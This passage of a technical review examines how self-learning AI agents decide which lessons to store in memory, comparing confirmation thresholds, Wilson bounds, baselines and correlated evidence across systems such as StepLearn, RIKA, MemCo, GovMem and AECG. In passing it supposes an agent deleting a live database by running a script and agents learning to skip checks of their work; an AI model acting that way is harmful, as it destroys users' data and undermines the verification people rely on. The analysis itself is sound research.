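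Huang and Ma apply the count to their example of the database whose label for finished orders changes from "completed" to "settled". The claim that every version uses "completed" starts with a count of one, which rises to two after a second task in the old version. The new label then lowers the count to one, so the agent never receives the false rule. The narrower claim, that the first version uses "completed", was available from the start.

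An agent could treat a chance failure the same way, recording "the export timed out on Friday" at once but keeping "the export tool is unreliable" only after repeated confirmation.

Huang and Ma compared four ways of admitting claims, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last column gives the share of claims that lowered later scores, across the three kinds of task:

| Admission rule | Database questions | Survival predictions | Software repairs | Harmful claims |
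|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.060 | −0.118 | 0.512 | – |
| Admit everything at once | 0.225 | −0.089 | 0.540 | 16–22% |
| Sort claims at random | 0.249 | −0.084 | 0.549 | 14–20% |
| Make everything wait | 0.265 | −0.070 | 0.557 | 5–7% |
| Sort claims by their evidence | 0.281 | −0.042 | 0.575 | 4–6% |

This is better evidence for waiting than StepLearn's results, because the rest of the system stayed the same. When every claim was admitted at once, the share of harmful claims was about 2.6 to 6 times as high as when claims were sorted by evidence, and scores were clearly lower on all three kinds of task. Admitting everything at once still achieved three-quarters of the gain from memory on the database questions. The difference of 0.016 on those questions between sorting claims and making them all wait could be chance, but the difference on the survival predictions probably isn't.

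Requiring any confirmation mattered much more than the exact threshold. Raising the threshold for inferred claims from one, which admits them immediately, to two, which requires one confirmation, increased the database score from 0.225 to 0.267. Thresholds of three, four and five all scored between 0.278 and 0.281. On the other two kinds of task, a threshold of two brought nearly the whole benefit. A threshold of two may be less effective for less predictable work. A query on an unchanged database returns the same rows each time, so seeing a pattern twice is better evidence there than it is for a tool that fails at random.

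### Allowing for short records

Two confirmations in two tests look as perfect as ten in ten, although they are much weaker evidence. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCo*, allow for this with the Wilson lower bound, which estimates the lowest success rate that is still plausible given the record. For a share $\hat p$ of supporting episodes among $n$, the bound is

$$W = \frac{n\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2} - z\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4}}}{n + z^2}$$

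A larger $z$ makes the estimate more cautious. With a perfect record, $\hat p$ is 1, the square root becomes $z/2$, and the formula simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$. For an ordinary 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96. Two successes in two trials then give $2/5.84$, or 0.34, and ten in ten give $10/13.84$, or 0.72.

MemCo uses a slightly less cautious, one-sided bound with $z = 1.645$ and accepts a lesson when the bound is at least 0.35:

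| Supporting episodes | Ordinary 95% lower bound | MemCo's bound | Accepted by MemCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.21 | 0.27 | No |
| 2 of 2 | 0.34 | 0.43 | Yes |
| 2 of 3 | 0.21 | 0.25 | No |
| 3 of 4 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Yes |
| 6 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 0.79 | Yes |

For up to four episodes, these decisions are the same as StepLearn's. But MemCo counts the source episode, so it can keep a lesson after a single confirmation.

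MemCo is a system for several agents that work in different environments. Each agent can use its own lessons immediately, but the bound is used to select which ones are shared with the other agents. In ALFWorld, Liao and colleagues compared the bound with the plain share of episodes that supported a lesson, using the same stored experience and the same threshold of 0.35. Using the bound cut the shared store from 736 lessons to 426. The success rate rose from 95.1% to 97.4% in familiar rooms and from 96.4% to 97.9% in new ones. That is 11 more successes in 588 runs, which could be chance, but a smaller store is still useful if it works at least as well.

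The threshold again made little difference to success. The shared store held 735 lessons at a threshold of 0.25, 426 at 0.35 and 294 at 0.50, while success stayed between 96.1% and 97.9%. A lesson with a perfect record needs one, two and three supporting episodes, respectively, to meet these thresholds. Most of the 309 lessons that disappeared between 0.25 and 0.35 had probably appeared in only one episode.

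Evidence can also differ in quality. Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, studied an agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. The agent grades its examples from G0 to G3 by how well their correctness has been established, and it weights the evidence when it calculates its confidence in a rule. With made-up weights that count running the code three times as much as a match with written documentation, a rule with three matches in its favor and one failed run against it would have 3 points out of 6, instead of 3 out of 4.

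Memory raised the agent's agreement with the reference code by only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grynets and colleagues found that 72% of the test items had the same reference answer as a training example. On the 103 items without this overlap, the gain was 0.002, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.011. A simple program that copied the answer of the most similar training example scored 0.222, while no system with a language model scored above 0.163. The agent graded its evidence carefully but still learned almost nothing that carried over to new tasks. These figures are for the memory as a whole, so they don't show whether weighting is better than counting.

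### Why a count needs a baseline

StepLearn, RIKA and MemCo all count how often a lesson's prediction comes true, but their rules for keeping a lesson don't account for how often the prediction would have come true anyway.

Suppose a lesson is useless, but the effect it predicts occurs in 60% of episodes regardless, and the episodes are independent. The chance that the first two tests both support the lesson is $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so StepLearn promotes it after two tests more than a third of the time. StepLearn also promotes the lesson after four tests if one of the first two contradicts it and the other three support it, which adds $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6^3 = 0.17$. By the fourth test, the useless lesson has a 53% chance of promotion.

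The result depends heavily on that 60%:

| How often the predicted effect occurs anyway | Useless lesson promoted after two tests | Promoted by the fourth test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 4% | 5% |
| 60% | 36% | 53% |
| 80% | 64% | 84% |
| 95% | 90% | 99% |

The agent in the earlier example had 100 candidate lessons, 10 of them useful. If the predicted effect occurred 80% of the time when the agent applied a useful lesson and 60% of the time otherwise, StepLearn would promote about 8 useful lessons and 48 useless ones within four tests. Only 15% of the promoted lessons would be useful, barely more than the 10% among the candidates. If the 60% rate were 5% instead, 97% of the promoted lessons would be useful.

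Repeated confirmation should therefore be much better at catching false lessons drawn from chance failures than those drawn from lucky successes. After a chance failure, an agent might write that the export tool will return an error. If the tool works 95% of the time, that prediction has almost no chance of passing repeated trials. After a lucky success, an agent that skipped its check of the totals might predict that the report will be fine without it. If the totals are right in 19 weeks out of 20, that lesson will almost certainly pass.

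A lesson's chance of promotion also depends on how its prediction is worded. After the same failed export, the agent could write that it should use the substitute tool and expect no error. If the substitute works 80% of the time, this lesson has an 84% chance of promotion by its fourth test, although both lessons lead the agent to abandon the better tool. StepLearn's format favors the second wording because it has the agent state a policy and the effect of following it.

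The "My Account" lesson has a similar weakness. Clicking nearly any link in a shop changes the page address, so confirming that part of the prediction is little evidence about this link. StepLearn also allows predictions about the next page's type. "The next page will be an account page" would have been a much better test, because few other clicks lead there.

If a prediction is still open when a step ends, StepLearn can use the result of the whole episode. A success counts as support. A failure counts as a contradiction only if the agent got stuck in a loop, and is otherwise ignored. With GPT-5 mini, the agent succeeded in 84% of its household episodes. A useless lesson judged only by episode results would therefore have a 71% chance of promotion after two episodes and a 90% chance by the fourth, even if every failure counted against it. Ignoring most failures raises those chances further.

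The other two rules have the same problem. RIKA's inferred claims need two more supporting observations than opposing ones after the source episode. Any claim that comes true more than half the time will reach that margin if it is tested enough times, unless RIKA forgets it first. MemCo's bound protects against short records but not against a high baseline. A record of six successes out of ten passes, even though a useless lesson would be expected to produce it when the baseline is 60%.

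One remedy is to compare the Wilson bound with the measured baseline instead of a fixed threshold. With MemCo's $z$, five supports in a row give a bound of 0.65, which is above a baseline of 60%. A useless lesson would get five in a row only 8% of the time, although checking the record after every episode gives it more chances to pass by luck. The stricter test also takes longer to accept useful lessons. If a lesson raises success from 60% to 80%, its typical record after ten episodes is eight out of ten, which gives a bound of only 0.54. A record of 16 out of 20 gives 0.62, which passes, but a weekly job would take about 20 weeks to produce it.

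### Confirmations that share an error

The arithmetic so far assumes that episodes are independent. If ten episodes share whatever made the prediction come true, they provide about as much evidence as one. A useless lesson with a 60% baseline would pass ten independent tests only 0.6% of the time, but it would pass ten tests with a single common cause 60% of the time. The Wilson lower bound for ten successes out of ten is 0.72, but it should be 0.21 if they amount to only one independent observation.

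*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) examines how to count repeated claims in systems with several agents. Five agents may make the same claim because each discovered it, or because four of them read the first one's note. They may also agree because they share a prompt, a tool or an outdated document. The paper's system, GovMem, groups related observations before counting them, then looks for counterevidence and decides whether to store the claim, reject it or send it to a person.

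The researchers tested GovMem on 120 human-labeled candidate memories from their own project's records. In a subset of 83, 46 candidates had independent support, and people judged 7 of them unsafe to store automatically. The other 37 had support that was copied, shared, untrusted or of unknown origin, and people judged 31 of them unsafe. Part of this gap comes from the labeling instructions, which let a candidate count as safe only if its support was independent or explicitly verified.

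Storing all 120 candidates would have made 44% of the stored memories unsafe. GovMem reduced that to 3%, but it sent 69% of the candidates to a person for review and automatically stored only 45% of the good ones. A much simpler rule, which sent every candidate without independent support to a person, was almost as safe. It sent 49% of the candidates for review and stored 88% of the good ones.

Results from outside the project were worse. Qi and colleagues had two people review 133 candidates from the public logs of coding agents. The reviewers judged none safe to store automatically. They rejected 114, including all 11 that an automatic verification check had approved, and marked the other 19 for further review.

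The researchers chose the 133 candidates as a stress test, and 72 of them already looked like mistakes made by an earlier version of the method, so the result doesn't show that agents never write a safe lesson. The two reviewers agreed on only 59% of the labels before they settled their differences, although there was no candidate that both wanted to store. Most of the rejected material was poor for reasons other than shared evidence, such as lists of files, standard output from a testing program, or an agent's account of a failed edit. The result is therefore mainly a warning about automatic signs of verification, because a system that relies on them could approve such material however many episodes it required.

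StepLearn's safeguards don't fully solve the problem either, because they exclude the source episode but not other attempts at the same task. The agent attempted every task five times, so a lesson from the first attempt could get both its confirmations from the second and third. A grader that wrongly rejects "$0.00", as one in WebArena did, will reject that answer every time, and a false lesson about what went wrong could fit each rejection. Requiring confirmation from a different task would help, unless the same grader makes the same mistake there.

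In the database study, Grynets and colleagues ran translated code and compared its results with Oracle's. They found that 10% to 22% of the programs PostgreSQL had accepted were wrong. Running these programs in PostgreSQL again without that comparison would not reveal the errors, because PostgreSQL would still accept them.

### What waiting costs

While a useful lesson awaits confirmation, the agent keeps making mistakes that the lesson would prevent. If the lesson would raise success from 60% to 80%, the agent loses two successes on average for every ten relevant episodes of delay. RIKA's trial found this kind of loss when even directly observed claims had to await confirmation, and the agent scored lower.

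Whether an agent should use an unconfirmed lesson depends on how often new lessons are true, and on how much true ones help compared with how much false ones hurt. Suppose a true lesson adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success and a false one takes away 5. If one new lesson in ten is true, using every lesson immediately lowers success by an average of 2.5 points. If one in four is true, it raises success by 1.25 points. The break-even point is one in five. A better model might write true lessons often enough that it shouldn't wait for confirmation, at least where errors do little harm.

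Lessons about rare events are harder to confirm. A lesson about closing the accounts at the end of the year would take two more years to confirm twice. RIKA would discard it long before then, because it drops any claim that stays below its threshold for three batches in a row. With five tasks per batch, an inferred claim must be confirmed within the next 10 to 14 tasks. If the relevant situation arises in one task in twenty, the chance that it arises at least twice more in that time is between 9% and 15%. RIKA also deletes the old evidence, so the count restarts at one the next time the situation arises.

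Removing this limit doesn't look like an easy improvement. Without forgetting, RIKA's database score fell from 0.281 to 0.263, and the other two scores fell slightly. It might be better to keep the plain record of a rare event but leave the general rule unconfirmed. RIKA's immediate route already allows this if the extractor writes the observation as a separate claim. An agent could then read that last December's closing failed after a permissions change, but not that permissions changes always cause failures.

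Waiting for a second occurrence before storing a warning is sometimes reckless. An agent that has deleted a live database by running a script should store a warning after the first deletion. The log may show the cause directly, and checking which database is open before running the script takes only seconds. StepLearn, RIKA and MemCo don't adjust their thresholds to the harm a mistake could do. A developer could let the agent store quick precautions on little evidence and require more for lessons that make it give up a good tool or skip a check.

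### Provisional use and later removal

Letting the agent use a new lesson for a limited time recovers some of the success lost while waiting for confirmation. When Zhao and colleagues withheld StepLearn's immediate copies, success on the website tasks fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-5 mini and 6.6 with Qwen. On the household tasks, it fell by 2.2 and 0.9 points, respectively. A false lesson can still spoil the episode that produced it, but it can't affect later episodes unless its hidden copy passes.

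MemCo at first limits a new lesson to the agent that wrote it. Agents using only their own lessons succeeded in 96.4% of runs in familiar rooms and 89.6% in new ones. With only shared lessons, they succeeded in 96.1% and 97.1%. Agents therefore lost little in familiar rooms before their lessons were shared, and gained most from other agents' lessons in new rooms.

A well-supported lesson can also become wrong, as when an update makes a recommended export tool unreliable. RIKA rechecks its counts after each batch and hides any claim that drops below the threshold, and MemCo removes shared lessons whose bound becomes too low. But these checks respond slowly when a lesson has a long record. For example, RIKA hides an inferred claim with a net count of 20 only after 18 net contradictions.

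*AECG* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps two records for each reusable procedure. The first counts all past results equally. The second multiplies the weight of every older result by 0.9 whenever a new one arrives. Suppose a procedure succeeds 20 times and then fails three times. If each result has full weight when it arrives and each record starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the first record gives a success rate of 84% and the second gives 67%. A large gap between the two prompts a review.

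To test this, Tian and colleagues introduced errors into four procedures that had been working well. The system reviewed a damaged procedure after an average of 3.8 uses, compared with 9.7 when it had only the long record. The agents succeeded in 64.5% of later tasks with both records, 58.2% with the long record alone and 49.3% without any reviews. A gradual change in a tool might take longer to notice than these planted errors.

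A review of failures can create new superstitions if it attributes them to whichever lesson the agent happened to be using. In AECG, a failure counts against a procedure only if two separate model judgments attribute it to that procedure with enough confidence. Successes don't have to pass such a test, which makes the records too favorable. Suppose an agent uses a single useless procedure, succeeds 60% of the time, and has one in ten of its failures attributed to the procedure. If successes and counted failures are weighted equally, the procedure's recorded success rate would be 94%.

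StepLearn's later monitoring is also better at finding harmful lessons than useless ones. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the removal of unhelpful lessons, GPT-5 mini's success on the household tasks fell from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth. On the website tasks, however, StepLearn removes a lesson only if its precision, calculated from the results of episodes in which the agent had the lesson, falls below 0.25. The agent succeeded in about 60% of all episodes, so it would succeed about as often with a lesson that had no effect, and that lesson would rarely be removed.

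Hiding admitted lessons from the agent in a random share of episodes would supply the missing baseline. It would also show whether a tool still works after a lesson has led the agent to avoid it. StepLearn's software can hide lessons this way, but Zhao and colleagues left that option off in their reported trials.
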